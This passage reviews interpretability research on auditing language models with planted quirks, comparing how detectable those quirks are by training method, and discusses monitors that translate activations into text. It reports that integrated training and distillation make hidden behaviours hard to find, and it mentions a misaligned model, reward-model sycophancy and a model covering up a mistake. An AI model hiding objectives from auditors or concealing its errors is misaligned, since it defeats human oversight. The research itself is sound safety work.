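If fine-tuning leaves artefacts, how easy a planted behaviour is to find should depend on how researchers planted it. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 models of about a billion parameters, each with one of three quirks. Some treat false facts about baking cakes as true, some favour Italian dishes whenever the conversation turns to food, and some mention submarines whenever it turns to the military.

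They instilled each quirk in seven ways. Six of these add the quirk after the model's normal training. The model learns it from example conversations, from documents, or from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, integrated training, changes some of the data in the DPO stage of the model's original training, so that the model learns the quirk along with everything else.

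They also used distillation to train 96 "student" models on the answers of "teacher" models that already had a quirk. Each student had a different architecture from its teacher.

A quirk that appears more often might be easier to find for that reason alone, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the integrated version. The researchers also excluded models whose quirk was noticeable in ordinary conversation.

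Their four ways of reading the models all used differences between activations before and after training:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- *Steering* adds the average difference while the model writes, and another model guesses the quirk from the results.
- The *logit lens* treats the difference as if it came from the last layer and lists the words it would favour.
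- The *Jacobian lens* does the same after correcting for what later layers usually do to an activation.

The results varied widely, and a training method that hid one quirk well often left another easy to find. Minder and colleagues had found mixing in unrelated data an effective remedy, but here it gave no consistent benefit. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it lowered the score twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall variation.

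Integrated training and distillation were more consistent. These are the oracle's average scores:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven training methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher with DPO added afterwards | 6.0% |
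| Distillation from a teacher with integrated training | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned afterwards are easy to interpret partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student encounters the quirk only in its teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't learn that style. Integrated training likewise spreads the quirk through varied data. It may also make comparison with the earlier model harder, because the difference presumably includes everything else the model learned at that stage.

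The low scores are much better evidence that earlier successes depended on side effects of training than that the quirk lacks a subspace. The oracle read activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. A model that favours Italian food when someone asks about dinner has no need to represent that preference during a question about tax. An objective that becomes active only when relevant should therefore score badly on this test, whether it is encoded in one direction or in many separate habits.

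In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) investigate why some model organisms are damaged more than others. They argue that a model organism should keep the original model's general abilities, and that its reasoning and activations should look normal. When they reanalysed 19 of the models with quirks, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So making a model organism more realistic doesn't necessarily make its behaviour harder to read.

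The pattern was less consistent in the researchers' own models, which have biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among models with this dosing bias, the Jacobian lens detected more of it in those with better medical accuracy. Among models with a gender bias, it detected less in those that had kept more of their chat quality. The researchers acknowledge that these are only correlations.

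They also found a simple way to limit the damage, which is to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*_original + *qW*_fine-tuned.

In one model biased by age, the bias was as frequent at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, but fell below the study's threshold at 0.6 and lower. Moving the model back toward the original also restored most of the medical accuracy it had lost. Fine-tuning evidently changes a model more than the behaviour requires, so a method that detects the change may be detecting the unnecessary part.

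### Is a taste for Italian food an objective?

A model can believe false facts about cakes and still aim to give the best baking advice it can. The submarine quirk looks like a habit of association, and so do several behaviours in AuditBench, such as growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on.

The preference for Italian food is closer to an objective, because the model could use it to choose between dishes, but it could equally be a tendency to write "risotto" when the subject is dinner. By Abel and Ho's standard, a goal has to combine with knowledge, so the model should also favour an Italian restaurant when its only information about the restaurants is the chefs' biographies. Reward-model sycophancy would meet this standard more easily, because what pleases a reward model differs from task to task, and a model with that aim has to work out what to do from its beliefs about reward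 models.

To find a causal subspace, researchers would need to swap activations between models trained for different objectives. They could start from one model and train two copies in the same way, except that one learns to favour Italian food and the other Japanese. They would then run both on the same question about food and replace part of the first copy's activation with the corresponding part of the second's. If that part holds the preference, the first copy should start choosing Japanese food, even from a shuffled numbered list, where copying over a word or an answer wouldn't help. The swap should leave its factual knowledge about food, such as what risotto is, intact.

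A failed swap would be harder to interpret. The preferences might exist only in the copies' weights, as in the agents that always seek the cheese or always seek the gem. The copies could also have learned to represent their preferences along unrelated directions.

### Objectives that nobody planted

An objective that arises by accident would develop alongside everything else the model learns, so it would probably resemble one planted by integrated training more than one planted by narrow fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours that enter earlier in training to be even harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that their models may be easier to investigate than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely.

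Wu and Che provide a rare test of something no experimenter planted. In the unmodified Qwen model, they found a group of residual features concerned with emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law and order. Subtracting these features reduced the share of social-issue answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%, and refusals on political questions from 100% to 64%. These effects were partial, unlike the complete suppression of the planted objectives.

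They stress that the finding is relative to the four models in the comparison. If those models had come from developers more like Qwen's, the same features might have counted as normal. For the same reason, the method would miss an objective that all the models shared, which is a serious gap if similar training tends to produce similar objectives. A political slant also isn't necessarily an objective.

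Some of the largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, but Lindsey announced in December 2026 that it now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account has proved difficult to produce, and translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in some of its monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

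*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translation tools. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the description to be true. Still, AI agents with the tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

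A monitor of this kind can be useful without locating an objective. If it reports that a model intends to cover up a mistake, someone can check the report regardless of whether the intention is represented in one direction or spread over many. Wentworth's proposal to retarget a model's search requires much more, because it needs a place in the model to write the new target.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a network's individual neurons are interpretable building blocks and that researchers have misread the evidence that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture. If the same is true of the parts of language models that choose between actions, researchers could test individual neurons instead of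 learning a direction by gradient descent. This would reduce the risk that the search itself creates the result it finds.
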